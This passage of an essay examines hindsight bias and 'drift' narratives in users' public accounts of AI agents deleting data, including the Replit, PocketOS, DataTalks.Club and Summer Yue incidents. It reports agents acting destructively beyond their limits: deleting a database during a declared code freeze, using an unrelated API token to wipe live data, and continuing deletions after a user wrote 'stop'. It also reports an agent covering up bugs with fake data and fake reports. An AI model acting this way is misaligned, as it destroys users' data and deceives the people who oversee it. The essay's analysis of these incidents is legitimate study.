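The experiments differ in how well they separate learning from bias. When Fischhoff asked only for probabilities, even students given a false ending had reason to believe it and revise their view of the war, and he accepted that some of the shift could be learning. Asking students to ignore the ending addresses this problem, because the correct answer is then whatever people who weren't told the ending say. The Nixon study has an even better standard, because the correct answer is each student's own written estimate.

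For events that happened, most of the students tended to guess that they had given higher probabilities than they really had, and correct use of the outcome as a hint would not explain this. Someone who has forgotten her estimate might reasonably use that hint, because a fair forecaster will usually have given higher probabilities to things that later happened, and the students' original predictions were fairly accurate except for events they considered very unlikely. But if they had used the hint correctly, they would have guessed too high for some of the events that happened and too low for others, with no overall tilt.

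People can show hindsight bias and still learn from the outcome. In a 2023 study by Groß, Kreis, Blank and Pachur, *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating*, people who learned the true values for some objects misremembered their own earlier estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, but also made better estimates for new objects. A user who misremembers what they expected before an incident may therefore still give good advice about which settings to avoid.

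Reasonable inference can mislead people who collect incident accounts, too. If 40% of deployments have a history of loosening and these fail twice as often as the others, a user who has lost data and can't remember what she changed could reasonably put the probability that she had loosened something at 57% (80 / 140). If she then writes that she had become lax, a reader who counts her post as evidence that loosening leads to failure is supporting that claim with a conclusion she drew from it.

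### Why people involved may claim less foresight

People who suffer an outcome sometimes call it less foreseeable than bystanders do. In *Effect of self-relevance of an event on hindsight bias*, Mark and Mellor (1991) asked people how foreseeable a round of layoffs had been. People in the surrounding community rated the layoffs most foreseeable, followed by workers who had kept their jobs, then workers who had been laid off. The difference between the two groups of workers also appeared in a regression-discontinuity analysis, which tests for a jump at the cut-off between groups.

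The study compares what people said afterwards, so it doesn't establish which group was right. Mark and Mellor note that the laid-off workers may have been protecting themselves from blame, but may also have remembered their shock, which would have kept their answers closer to what they had expected.

Later studies with tighter controls had similar results. In *I couldn't have seen it coming* (Mark, Boburka and colleagues, 2003), people played a stock-market game. Players who suffered an extreme loss called it less foreseeable than their opponents and observers did. No other type of outcome produced such a difference. In *The Effects of Disappointment on Hindsight Bias for Real-World Outcomes* (Pezzo and Beckstead), 153 students estimated the chances of 30 events in their own lives over the next two months and later recalled those estimates. Among the events that occurred, the bias was smaller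 for the bad ones. Because this study had the original estimates, it shows that bad outcomes can reduce the distortion of memory itself.

The opposite pattern also occurs. Roese and Vohs cite a study of the 1999 Israeli election in which disappointed supporters of Benjamin Netanyahu showed more hindsight bias than his opponents. One explanation they offer is that people who felt in control of a bad outcome, such as a setback at work, protect themselves by denying that they could have known, while people who only watched, as voters do, can say they saw it coming without harming themselves. Another is that a bad event can make people feel that it was inevitable even though they deny that they could have foreseen it.

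An agent's user fits both descriptions, because she chose the settings but may have only been watching, or asleep, when the agent acted. This explanation predicts that she will call the deletion unforeseeable if she feels responsible for the settings, and will claim to have doubted the agent all along if she sees herself as a bystander to a malfunction. Her judgement also depends on her temperament. *Hindsight Bias in Depression* reports experiments in which people with more depressive symptoms judged imagined bad outcomes as more foreseeable and more inevitable.

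### What an agent's user may say afterwards

Knowing the outcome can therefore push a user towards two quite different statements.

After an AI agent deletes something, a user may say "I had grown careless" even though she never changed a setting. Knowing about the deletion makes her earlier trust in the agent seem important, and she may remember doubts that she didn't have. Carelessness also provides a simple explanation, even if the real cause was a weakness that had been there from the start.

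A user who had switched off three safeguards in two months might still say after a deletion that "nobody could have known." She may sincerely believe it, particularly if switching them off seemed trivial at the time. But the statement can also be accurate, for example if a software update alone caused the deletion.

The strength of such a statement as evidence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. In an invented example, half of the users who loosened their settings admit to carelessness, as do 20% of those who did not. The ratio is 2.5, so an admission raises a 40% probability of loosening to about 63%. If hindsight raises that 20% to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.25 and an admission raises the probability only to about 45%. If self-protection also stops some users who loosened their settings from admitting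 to carelessness, the ratio falls further.

Nobody has measured these rates for users of agents. The experiments involved wars, elections, layoffs and patients, so they are better evidence for the direction of each effect than for its size. They do show that a sincere statement either way is weak evidence unless something written earlier supports it.

### What reduces the bias

Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect, but that helping them reconstruct their earlier perspective might reduce it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it than in other studies.

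Expertise does not reliably protect people from hindsight bias. According to Roese and Vohs, a 1991 meta-analysis linked expertise to less bias, but a 2004 meta-analysis, with more studies and a stricter definition of expertise, found no relation. A security engineer who reviews an agent incident may therefore need the same safeguards as anyone else.

Roese and Vohs call one method consistently effective against hindsight bias, which is to explain how things could have turned out differently. The pooled result from Guilbault and colleagues seems to conflict with this, though an average that includes ineffective methods could hide the effect of a useful one. In one experiment, physicians read a patient's symptoms and then learned which of several diagnoses had proved correct. Those who had to give a reason for each candidate diagnosis showed less hindsight bias than the others, but they still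 showed some.

To counter hindsight bias after an agent deletes a table, its user could explain how the same thing might have happened even if she had never relaxed the settings, and how the relaxed settings might have caused no harm for another year. Two or three alternatives are enough. In experiments that Roese and Vohs review, people who had to think of ten alternatives showed more bias than people who had to think of two. Those who had to think of ten found the task difficult and took the difficulty as a sign that nothing else could have happened.

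Roese and Vohs report that some thoughts about how things could have gone differently can strengthen hindsight bias, because they make the real outcome easier to explain. For example, "If only I had left the prompts on" considers another outcome but also names a satisfying cause for the real one.

If an estimate was written down beforehand, somebody can look it up and check the later memory against it. In the Nixon study, students who had never made predictions and had to reconstruct what they would have said showed about as much bias as students who had made them, so stating an estimate evidently did little to protect the memory of it. Fischhoff and Beyth also explain that someone who gave an event a 30% chance but remembers giving it 50% may resolve to prepare for 50% risks in future, and then be caught unprepared again by the next 30% risk. An agent's user would need only a dated, two-line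 note stating what she is switching off and how likely she thinks that is to cause damage.

Reviewers can also judge the decision without knowing the outcome. The results from Caplan and colleagues are a strong argument for this, although they tested how knowing the outcome affects judgement rather than whether hiding it improves reviews. A reviewer of an agent incident could receive the settings history and the transcript up to just before the destructive command, and then judge whether the supervision was reasonable. But a request to review a run already suggests that something went wrong. The organiser would need to include runs that ended well, cut them off at similar points, and ask the same questions about every run.

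## How a story turns separate events into a gradual decline

Someone who remembers every settings change correctly can still give a misleading account of an incident, because she has to choose which changes to mention. She may make dozens of small decisions over a few months with an agent, but a post about a deleted database table has room for four or five. The same history can look like a slow decline or a sudden accident, depending on which ones she picks.

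### How people build an incident story

People who explain an accident usually start from the accident and work back. They tend to go through six steps:

1. They fix the end point, such as the deletion of a database table.
2. They search backwards for events that could have led to it.
3. They drop the events that led nowhere.
4. They put the rest in order.
5. They supply causes to connect them.
6. They draw a moral, such as "never give an agent your password".

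None of this requires dishonesty, and some of it is unavoidable, since nobody would read a complete account of three months' work. Steps 3 and 5 carry the most risk because readers can't see what the author left out, and they often assume that one event caused the next when events are presented in a neat order.

Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, discusses the investigation of an airliner that hit a mountain near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The investigators attributed the crew's errors to haste. The flight was almost two hours late, and the captain had asked the first officer to "keep the speed up in the descent". About ten minutes later, the two men took four seconds to accept a different runway, and the first officer remarked that they would "have to scramble to get down". Dekker objects that the investigators took these fragments from more than half an hour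 of flying, during which the crew did and said much else. Each remark had its own context, but the investigators grouped them under "hurry" and then used hurry to explain the crash, which he calls a tautology.

Dekker doesn't show that the crew were unhurried, and the word "scramble" suggests that they felt rushed. He objects to the method. To test the explanation fairly, an investigator would have to look just as hard for moments when the crew took their time.

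Dekker describes two other habits of investigators that affect how they understand agent incidents. Looking back, an investigator sees a series of wrong choices, although the people involved may not have noticed they were making any. A developer who clicks "don't ask again" in the middle of a job may only be trying to dismiss a dialog box. Investigators also compare what people did with written rules and can nearly always find a mismatch, but he points out that such mismatches also occur when there is no accident.

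If an account of an agent incident starts on the day the team was most cautious, almost any later change will look like a decline. In Dekker's view, an accident has no true beginning, so investigators should state where they start and why.

### One recording and several causes

Better records solve only part of this problem. Air-crash investigators often have a recording of the pilots' words and of the aircraft's movements, which is more than most users of agents keep. In *An Accident of History*, the historian of science Peter Galison shows that even with such records, investigators look for one act or one faulty part to call the cause, but also keep finding further conditions without which the crash would not have happened.

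One of his cases is the Air Florida jet that took off from Washington in a snowstorm in January 1982 and hit a bridge over the Potomac. Ice had probably blocked a pressure probe, so the main thrust gauge read too high and the engines delivered much less power than the crew believed. In a simulator, neither the low power nor the ice on the wings was fatal alone, but together they reproduced the crash. The investigators also found that a de-icing truck with a non-standard nozzle had sprayed a mixture with 18% glycol instead of 30%, and that the plane had waited a long time to take off after de-icing. With all these conditions known, the US National Transportation Safety Board placed the immediate responsibility on the captain, who had not abandoned the take-off or applied full power in time.

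Others later used the same cockpit recording to tell a different story. During the take-off run, the first officer said of the instruments "that's not right", then "maybe it is", then "I don't know". A training textbook treated the crash as a failure of communication, in which the first officer did not press his concerns and the captain did not respond to them. Robert Buck, an airline pilot, replied that the two men were trying to work out what was happening, and that colleagues knew the first officer as assertive. Galison adds that the first officer may have said "I don't know" simply because he didn't know.

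In another case, official American and French investigators disagreed about why a French-built ATR-72 crashed at Roselawn, Indiana, in October 1994. The American investigators concluded that ice had built up beyond the reach of the plane's de-icing system and made a control surface move suddenly, and they criticised the manufacturer and the French regulator. The French investigators concluded that the American crew had flown too long in freezing drizzle, outside the conditions for which the plane was certified, and they criticised the American regulator.

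The records did settle some questions. Engineers taped over the probe on a similar Boeing 737 and got the same false reading, which made the gauge explanation hard to dispute. But people could still disagree about how far back to trace the causes and which of them to stress. The transcript of an agent's run probably has the same limits. It may prove which command deleted a table, but not whether the story should begin with that command, a settings change in March or the vendor's design.

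Investigators' expectations affect where they stop looking for causes. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2011), in *Human and organizational biases affecting the management of safety*, quote the safety researcher Erik Hollnagel's phrase "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find". They report that in Sweden, accident investigators in some industries, such as rail, tended to blame individual error, while those in others paid more attention to working conditions. They also note that the more serious an event is, the less willing people are to accept that it happened by chance, partly because a chance event could happen to them too. A story of gradual decline explains the event without chance, and someone who has been reading about drift knows to look for signs of it.

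### The same ten events told twice

The following history is invented. A team of four runs an online shop and uses an agent to help maintain it.

- **5 January:** The team installs the agent, which asks before every command.
- **19 January:** A developer lets it run the shop's tests without asking.
- **2 February:** The agent deletes a folder of product photos after a developer approves the command. The team restores the folder and blocks the agent's delete command.
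- **16 February:** A developer lets the agent run Python scripts without asking.
- **9 March:** The team starts having a second person check every database change.
- **30 March:** The team lets the agent edit files without asking.
- **20 April:** The team drops the second check for the test database but keeps it for the live one.
- **18 May:** The vendor replaces the model behind the agent.
- **19 May:** A colleague who is writing a sales report puts the password for the live database in a shared settings file.
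- **20 May:** The team asks the agent to empty the test database. It runs a Python script that picks up the new password and deletes the customer table from the live database.

One member of the team could describe this as drift:

> In January, the agent had to ask before every command. Within two weeks, we were letting it run tests without asking. We allowed Python scripts in February and file edits in March. In April, we stopped double-checking changes to the test database. A month later, the agent deleted our customer table.

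Another could describe a sudden break:

> After the agent deleted a folder in February, we blocked its delete command. In March, we began double-checking database changes. Within two days in May, the vendor replaced the model and a colleague put the live password where the agent could read it. The next day, the agent deleted our customer table.

Every sentence in both versions agrees with the list. The drift version depends most on omitting the entry for 9 March. The team had no second check in January and was still checking changes to the live database in May, so its rules for database changes were stricter in May than in January. Without the 9 March entry, the partial loosening in April looks like a further decline from a safer start.

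Leaving out 2 February also makes the drift version more convincing, because readers can't see that the team allowed Python scripts only two weeks after the agent had deleted the team's photos, rather than after a stretch of success. The drift version is also longer because it includes letting the agent run tests and edit files, neither of which helped it reach the live database. Without those two steps, only two relaxations remain, which is weak evidence of a long decline.

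The sudden-break version depends on leaving out the change on 16 February that let Python scripts run without a prompt. After that, the agent could use a script to delete things even though its delete command was blocked. A prompt on 20 May would have given somebody a chance to refuse, though users approve most prompts. This version also leaves out the change in April, after which nobody had to check the agent's work on the test database.

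Neither version explains why the team relaxed anything, because the list contains no reasons. A reader of the first version will probably assume that earlier success persuaded the team to do so, since each step follows naturally from the one before.

A different ending would again change which events the story includes. If the agent had broken the checkout page with a bad edit, 30 March would become the turning point and the story would no longer include the password, even though the events before 20 May would be the same.

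Dekker's recommended method would reduce these problems. The investigator first describes the events in the ordinary language of the people who did the work, with as little psychology as possible. The investigator then adds what those people could see at each point and what they were trying to do. Finally, the investigator introduces concepts such as overconfidence, linking each to specific entries so that others can check the inference. Dekker still calls the result "a fictional story, an approximation" that new evidence may overturn. For the online shop, the method would at least require the team to publish the tightenings together with the relaxations.

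### What Vaughan found in NASA's files

Much of the thinking about drift descends from Vaughan's account of the Challenger accident. The presidential commission that investigated the accident learned that, on the night before the launch, engineers at a contractor had objected because of the cold, and that NASA managers had gone ahead anyway. Its report gave the impression that the managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, recounts that she believed this and chose the case as an example of misconduct by an organisation. In the thirteenth month of her research, she examined the three most controversial apparent rule violations in detail and found that the managers had followed NASA's rules. She then discarded her hypothesis of misconduct and started again.

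Other parts of the commission's story changed when she read the original documents. In 1985, after serious damage to the O-rings, NASA placed a "launch constraint" on the booster rockets, which called for an extra review. A manager then waived the constraint before each of that year's remaining flights. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document that allowed an exception once the review was complete, but the commissioners thought he had ignored the constraint.

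The commission's report also cited a 1977 memo by Leon Ray, a NASA technician, as calling the booster joint's design unacceptable. Ray had actually written that making "no change" to the design was unacceptable, and he had listed several changes that would make it acceptable. He later joined the team that carried them out.

The physicist Richard Feynman, one of the commissioners, was astonished to find the words "acceptable risk" on engineering charts for the boosters. He compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. The commission had looked only at the charts for the part that failed. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other parts of the shuttle, along with a document written before the first shuttle flight that explained the phrase. Because the shuttle was experimental, engineers had to decide before each launch whether the remaining risks were acceptable. The phrase meant they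 had followed this procedure.

Vaughan attributes the commission's mistakes to lack of time and to hindsight. The commission had three months, and its members searched a huge database by name and keyword, which separated documents from their history. Its staff proposed witnesses who could explain the bad decisions. Fifteen working engineers had joined the discussion the night before the launch, but the commission called only the seven who had opposed launching. Without testimony from the other eight, the dispute looked like one between reckless managers and careful engineers.

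Her own method was much slower. She had access to more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents, and she reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 onwards in the order people made them. For each decision, she compared what participants said afterwards with documents showing what they had done at the time. She decided against sorting the interviews by topic, partly because that would have separated each statement from the rest of the person's account.

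The documents showed how engineers came to accept O-ring damage that they had first treated as a sign of danger. Their first decision to fly with the damage set a numerical standard, and the successful flight that followed made that decision a precedent for later ones. The engineers who later opposed the Challenger launch had produced the charts that justified these decisions. Vaughan concluded that the accident resulted from a mistake rather than misconduct.

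Her account therefore relies heavily on records made at the time by people who did not know how things would end. The engineers had written down their reasons before each flight, so she could check the order of the decisions and how earlier success influenced them. Someone who applies the same idea to a deleted inbox usually has only a few posts written after the event.

Even so, Vaughan knew the outcome when she began, and the commission had collected the documents because the boosters failed. She also used interviews from after the accident to interpret them. When she sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, almost none of them disputed her conclusions, but this is weak confirmation because her account cleared them of deliberate wrongdoing. The one objection came from Roger Boisjoly, the contractor's engineer who had argued hardest against the launch. He told her, "You make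 us sound like puppets," and his objection illustrates how an account of gradual change can obscure attempts to stop it.

### Whether drift can be found behind any accident

Vaughan's discovery about the charts is also a problem for the drift account. If NASA was accepting known risks throughout the shuttle, it was also accepting them in parts that never caused a disaster.

The same seems to be true of workplaces in general. Reiman and Rollenhagen write that local departures from written procedure are often the norm. They cite Mathilde Bourrier, who studied nuclear plant maintenance and argued that adjusting the rules, and sometimes breaking them, is constant and necessary. People regard these adjustments as bad only when something goes wrong. According to Reiman and Rollenhagen, Dekker himself sees drift as a normal by-product of organisational activity. If that is right, finding drift before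 an accident does little to explain the accident, because drift is also common in organisations that don't have one.

Chance alone can also produce material for a story of decline. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team makes nine changes to its safeguards, each equally likely to relax or tighten them. There is a 91% chance that at least three of the changes are relaxations. An author who leaves out the tightenings could present nearly any such team as an example of drift.

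The concept of drift is also hard to test because it fits so many kinds of evidence. In Dekker and Shawn Pruchnicki's summary of theories of how accidents develop, risk rises gradually and the people involved essentially fail to recognise it. This fits a case where nobody was worried at the time, but it can also fit one where somebody was worried and the others carried on, because one can say that they had become used to the danger. The sociologist Scott Snook defined "practical drift" as the slow separation of practice from written procedure, but the engineers in Vaughan's history were following procedure. A team can therefore count as having drifted whether it broke its rules or kept them. Grøtan, in *The Stratified And Dialectical Anatomy Of Organizational Resilience*, calls practical drift and the normalization of deviance powerful metaphors for explaining failure in retrospect, but "very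 difficult to spot in action".

One reply is that drift describes a process and was never meant to predict which organisations will fail. On this view, Vaughan's history is valuable because it explains how competent people came to accept damage that had alarmed them at first. The explanation could be correct even if other teams went through the same process and avoided disaster by luck, and it could be useful because it identifies decisions that somebody could have reconsidered. This seems a fair defence of her book. It is less help to someone who wants to know why one agent deleted a database while thousands of others with similar settings did not, or whether restoring the approval prompts would have prevented the deletion.

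Vaughan (2024) describes her later book on air traffic control as her "negative case" because it studies a system that mostly gets things right. This makes her approach less open to the objection that it always finds decline. But a single system that she chose herself can't show how often gradual relaxation occurs without an accident.

A stronger reply is that the drift account makes testable predictions about the order of changes and the reasons for them. Relaxations should outnumber tightenings by more than chance would explain. In the example with nine changes, chance alone would produce seven or more relaxations in only 9% of histories, so finding seven would be some evidence of drift if the investigator had counted every change. The relaxations should also follow quiet periods, and the reasons people recorded at the time should refer to earlier success. A note such as "no problems for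 a month, so I'm turning off the prompts" would support the account. If the team had made all its relaxations on the first day, or its notes mentioned only deadlines, that would count against it. Vaughan's first hypothesis failed a test of this kind when she compared it with NASA's rules.

Vaughan found the same gradual slide in the history of foam strikes before the Columbia accident. But the board that investigated the accident brought her in because of her book on Challenger, and she wrote a chapter of its report. The resemblance between the two accidents may well be real, but it isn't an independent test of her theory.

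These predictions are harder to use with agents than with space shuttles. NASA required a written risk assessment before every launch, but a developer who adds an allow rule seldom writes down a reason, and a missing reason is not evidence for or against drift. There is also no agreed number of tightenings that would rule out drift. A team's history could also match every prediction when drift did not cause its accident. Even if a note from 20 April showed that the agent's success had led the online shop's team to drop the second check, the agent could not have deleted the live customer table before somebody put the password in the settings file on 19 May.

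## What users' public accounts record and leave out

Readers could check the two stories about the online shop against the full list of changes, but readers of a real incident usually have only the story. Four people have published well-known accounts of their own incidents. Jason Lemkin lost a database in July 2025, Summer Yue lost emails in February 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost a website's whole infrastructure a few days later, and Jer Crane lost his company's database in April. Yue and Grigorev blamed themselves for trusting an agent too much, whereas Lemkin and Crane mostly criticised the products. None of the four is known to have given a date for any loosening of safeguards that happened before the day of the failure.

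### Posts from before the deletion

Lemkin invests in software companies and founded SaaStr, a business community. He was building an app on Replit, a platform where users describe what they want and an agent writes the program, and he posted about it on X as he went. Bruce Gil of Gizmodo dates the first posts to 11 July. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* covers the posts from 13 July (Day 4 by Lemkin's count) to 17 July (Day 8), when things went badly wrong. The Stack reproduces his 18 July post announcing that Replit had deleted "our entire database".

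Lemkin wrote the early posts before he knew about the deletion, so hindsight can't have affected them. They show trouble well before 18 July. On Day 8 he complained that the agent had been "lying and being deceptive all day" and had covered up bugs with fake data and fake reports. Dhaka Stream quotes another complaint, apparently from a few days before the deletion, about "a parallel, fake algo" that made the app look as if it still worked. The drift account requires a run of success, which Lemkin hardly had. He had been using the agent for only nine days and had already called it "rogue".

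The only change the user is known to have made to the safeguards was to tighten them by declaring a code freeze, meaning that nothing in the program should change. Fortune (2025) describes the freeze as a protective measure for live systems, but SFist (2025) mentions "clear instructions" to pause all changes, which sounds more like a request to the agent than a lock. If so, the agent still had all the access it needed to delete the database. Replit's chief executive promised two days later to separate development and live databases automatically, so the lack of separation was probably a weakness from the start.

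The posts quoted in the press don't establish whether Lemkin had learned to tolerate warning signs, as NASA's engineers did. He kept building after he found the fake algorithm and called the process "addictive", which could suggest that he had. But the engineers wrote down why they considered the damage acceptable, and the quoted posts contain no such reasoning. The posts also cover only a little of the work, which TechTarget puts at 100 hours. Lemkin chose what to post for an audience, and if he had dismissed a permission prompt on Day 3, he would have had no particular reason to mention it.

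The posts were less reliable about the consequences. Anyone who read only those of 18 July would have thought the data was permanently lost. The agent's output included a claim that nobody could roll the database back, and The Stack notes that Lemkin seemed to believe it, although Replit's quick-start guide described a rollback that covered database changes. Replit did recover the data, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a repost on a university blog. SFist adds that Lemkin kept using the product after what he called "mega improvements".

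### A history built from other customers' complaints

Crane founded PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations and payments. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes an agent in Cursor doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent ran into a mismatch in login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It used an API token, a string that works like a password for software, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. One command deleted the live database and its backups in nine seconds.

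Crane posted his account the day after the deletion. He wrote that it was Saturday and that the failure had happened on Friday afternoon, the day after a Railway announcement of 23 April, so the deletion happened on Friday 24 April 2026. Some retellings instead give 25 April, the date of the post. A FreeBSD forum thread with the same title as the post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, preserves the post's address on X, and the number in that address encodes a time of 18:14 UTC on 25 April.

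An error of one day is harmless in most retellings, but it can matter when putting changes in order. At the online shop, the new model, the password and the deletion came on three consecutive days. Crane's own figures are also slightly inconsistent. If he works in a mainland US time zone, he posted at most about 26 hours after a deletion on Friday afternoon, but he writes of "30+ hours". He may have counted loosely or added to the text later.

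At that point, Crane wrote, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. PocketOS later got its data back, so people who quote only the original post overstate the loss.

Crane includes a history of lax safety, but it is about the vendors and their other customers. He lists a bug in Plan Mode that a Cursor team member acknowledged in December 2025, a user who watched an agent delete a dissertation, another deletion that cost $57,000, complaints on Cursor's forum and a hostile opinion piece in The Register. He concludes that "the pattern is clear." He also writes that Railway's customers had been asking for years for tokens with narrower permissions.

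If this history is accurate, it suggests that the vendors left known gaps open, but it is not evidence that PocketOS supervised its agent less closely in April than in January. Crane doesn't mention when he learned of the complaints. If he had read them before April and carried on as before, that would be some evidence of how much risk he tolerated. He may instead have searched for them after the deletion, when he already knew what had gone wrong.

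By Crane's account, most of the weaknesses in his own case had been there from the start. Railway's tokens gave full authority over an account, including the power to delete live data. The interface didn't ask for confirmation, and Railway stored the backups in the same volume as the data. The token in the file is harder to classify, because Crane doesn't say whether PocketOS put it there before or after starting to use the agent.

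Crane writes that the setup was "exactly what these vendors tell developers to do", and that Cursor's published advice emphasises human approval for privileged operations, but he doesn't say whether Cursor needed anyone's approval before it ran the command. The missing confirmation step he complains about was in Railway's interface. A reader therefore can't tell whether auto-approve was on, or whether someone had turned it on after a period without problems.

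Similarly, the age of the backup doesn't show whether PocketOS used to make separate copies regularly and stopped in January, or had only ever made them now and then. The first would mean that its precautions loosened at a known date. Crane blames Railway for storing backups in the wrong place, which gives readers little reason to ask about his own copies.

He also writes that the vendors' failures made the deletion "not only possible but inevitable". Roese and Vohs count this feeling of inevitability as one level of hindsight bias. His own account gives reason to doubt that the deletion was inevitable, because he writes that the weaknesses at Railway affect every customer with live data on the platform, and presumably most of those customers still have their data.

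### From over-reliance to overconfidence

Grigorev accepts much more of the blame. He runs DataTalks.Club, which offers free data engineering courses, and hosted its course platform on Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed the platform with Terraform, a tool that builds and removes cloud infrastructure from written instructions. Terraform lists what it has built in a "state file", and without that file it has no record of what already exists.

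Grigorev, in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, gives a timeline that begins at about 10 p.m. on 26 February 2026. He had asked Claude Code to add a second website to the same Terraform setup. Claude advised him to keep the two apart, but he wanted to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The events then went as follows:

1. The state file was on his old computer, so Terraform began to build everything again from nothing.
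2. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates.
3. He copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the empty state file with one that described the live platform.
4. The agent proposed `terraform destroy`, which removes everything in the state file. Grigorev thought this would remove the duplicates and let it run.

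By about 11 p.m. the platform, two and a half years of coursework and the automatic backups were gone. AWS restored a hidden copy 24 hours later.

*I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* was published about a week after the incident it describes, and dsr12 (2026) posted the link to the forum Hacker News on 6 March. The writer says, "This incident was my fault." He writes that he "over-relied on the AI agent to run Terraform commands" and that delegating them removed the last layer of safety.

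"Removed" suggests that the layer had been there before. The newsletter doesn't make clear whether Grigorev reviewed every Terraform plan himself until that evening, did so until some week in January, or had always let agents run Terraform. It mentions a "Terraform auto-approve command", but that refers to an option that skips Terraform's own confirmation prompt. Someone searching incident reports for the phrase could easily mistake it for an agent setting.

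In a later, undated interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev adds that he was running Claude Code in "skip-permissions mode", apparently another name for bypassPermissions mode. He doesn't say when he adopted it. According to Anthropic's August count, a quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode, so finding it in a session that failed is not surprising.

The mode probably did contribute to the damage, mostly at the start. In the interview, Grigorev recalls that the agent was already creating the unwanted resources while he was still taking in how many there were. If it had waited for him, there might have been no duplicates to clean up and no reason to run the destroy command. A prompt before that final command might have changed nothing. In a reply that appears to be his, posted under the newsletter, he writes that he saw the agent running the command and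 "was fine with it", because he didn't know that the state file had changed.

Other parts of the story changed between the two tellings. In the newsletter, the agent argues that `terraform destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler", while in the interview it finds deleting things one by one "boring". In the interview, he also says he explicitly warned the agent that this was production and that it must show him a list first, a warning absent from the newsletter. In March he said he had relied too much on the agent, but in the interview he described his remaining problem as "overconfidence in my Terraform skills".

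The two diagnoses are compatible, but they imply different histories. If he had come to trust the agent, it should have had successes before the failure. If he trusted his own knowledge of Terraform, that confidence may have come from years of doing the work by hand, and the agent's record would hardly matter. Only the first diagnosis would fit an account in which he became less cautious after months of using an agent without incident.

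Most of the decisions described in the Rootly interview were made in a single evening, although Rootly's introduction calls them "a chain of small, reasonable-sounding decisions", which sounds much like drift. The interviewee says he shared the setup because of the monthly bill. When he let the agent run Terraform, the first result was an alarming list of resources rather than a reassuring success.

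Others changed the story further. *Claude Code wiped entire production database*, by deepakness, copies text from Grigorev's post on X that opens by blaming the software and omits the self-blame found in the newsletter. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, reports for Fortune that Grigorev had removed safety checks by letting the agent make and execute changes end to end. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026), an AI-generated entry, gives "overreliance and insufficient safeguards" as the cause and states that he lost the data, although AWS had restored it before he published anything.

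On Hacker News, one reader wrote that the destroy command "obviously" deletes the database. The same reader claimed that the agent created the surplus resources because it had unpacked an archive, and that Grigorev let it continue without investigating. According to the newsletter, Grigorev stopped the agent and asked why it was creating them, and the archive came only later. The reader could have opened the full account with one click, but put the events in the wrong order and made Grigorev look more careless.

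### The question Yue was answering

Yue's remark about overconfidence after weeks on her test inbox appears genuine from the copies available. PC Gamer and Windows Central quote it in the same words, and IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* includes a copy of the post dated 23 February 2026.

Yue was answering another user's question, which Windows Central also quotes. The user asked whether she had been testing the agent's guardrails on purpose or had made "a rookie mistake". She chose the second option and repeated its wording. She might have said the same if nobody had asked, but the question offered only two explanations and left out others, such as compaction, which she blamed in a separate post.

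She also doesn't say what the overconfidence led her to do. She most likely connected the agent to her real inbox sooner than she should have, but she may instead have watched the real run less closely, for example by following it from her phone. The post supports either reading. Her instruction began "Check this inbox too", which suggests that she kept the same approval rule for both inboxes.

Her best evidence is a screenshot, which Willison describes in detail. It shows the agent's commands alongside her messages. At 6:00 p.m. she asks what is going on, at 6:01 she tells the agent not to do that, at 6:02 she tells it to stop, and at 6:03 she writes "STOP OPENCLAW". This part of her account was recorded at the time, though it covers only a few minutes.

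The times also help to date the exchange. Goldman (2026) had reported the story in Fortune by 2:33 p.m. Eastern time on 23 February, so if Yue's phone was set to a US time zone, the exchange took place on 22 February at the latest. The AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* lists the incident under 23 February, the date of her posts.

Retellings disagree about how much email Yue lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted her entire inbox, Windows Central that it deleted hundreds of emails, and the AI Incident Database that it tried to delete emails. In the screenshot, one of the agent's commands targets mail older than 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. This makes Goldman's version doubtful, but the screenshot doesn't show how much the agent deleted. PC Gamer's writer raises the possibility that none of it happened, since Yue never sent the single word "stop", which another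 user said would have worked. He concedes that people don't always think clearly in a panic.

Yue reported removing the agent's "be proactive" instructions, but according to CoClaw's *Summer Yue and the Inbox Deletion That Made Approval Feel Fragile*, she had encouraged the agent to be proactive. Windows Central, one of the article's nine listed public sources, quotes her saying she removed those instructions. Someone who relied on the CoClaw article would wrongly record that Yue reported loosening her limits on the agent.

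### What would corroborate the self-blame

"I over-relied on the agent" and "I got overconfident" could both describe a real loosening, but only older records could confirm it.

Grigorev's command history might show when he first ran Claude Code without permission checks, and older transcripts might show whether he used to read Terraform plans before letting the agent apply them. If he read every plan until January and then stopped, that would be good evidence that his oversight loosened over time. But if he had let the agent apply unread plans since its first week, he would have relied on it too much from the start.

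After the incident, he took away the agent's permission to run Terraform commands, and he now reviews every plan himself. These changes show that the agent had the permission on 26 February, but they don't corroborate anything he says about the previous autumn.

Yue's case would depend on what happened during the weeks with the test inbox. Transcripts from those weeks could show whether she checked each suggested deletion at first and later approved them in batches. A message to a colleague such as "three weeks without a mistake, I'm connecting my real mail" would directly support her explanation. A plan from before the trial to switch inboxes after a fixed period would count against it, because the good weeks would then have had little effect on her decision. CoClaw correctly points out that no session logs are public.

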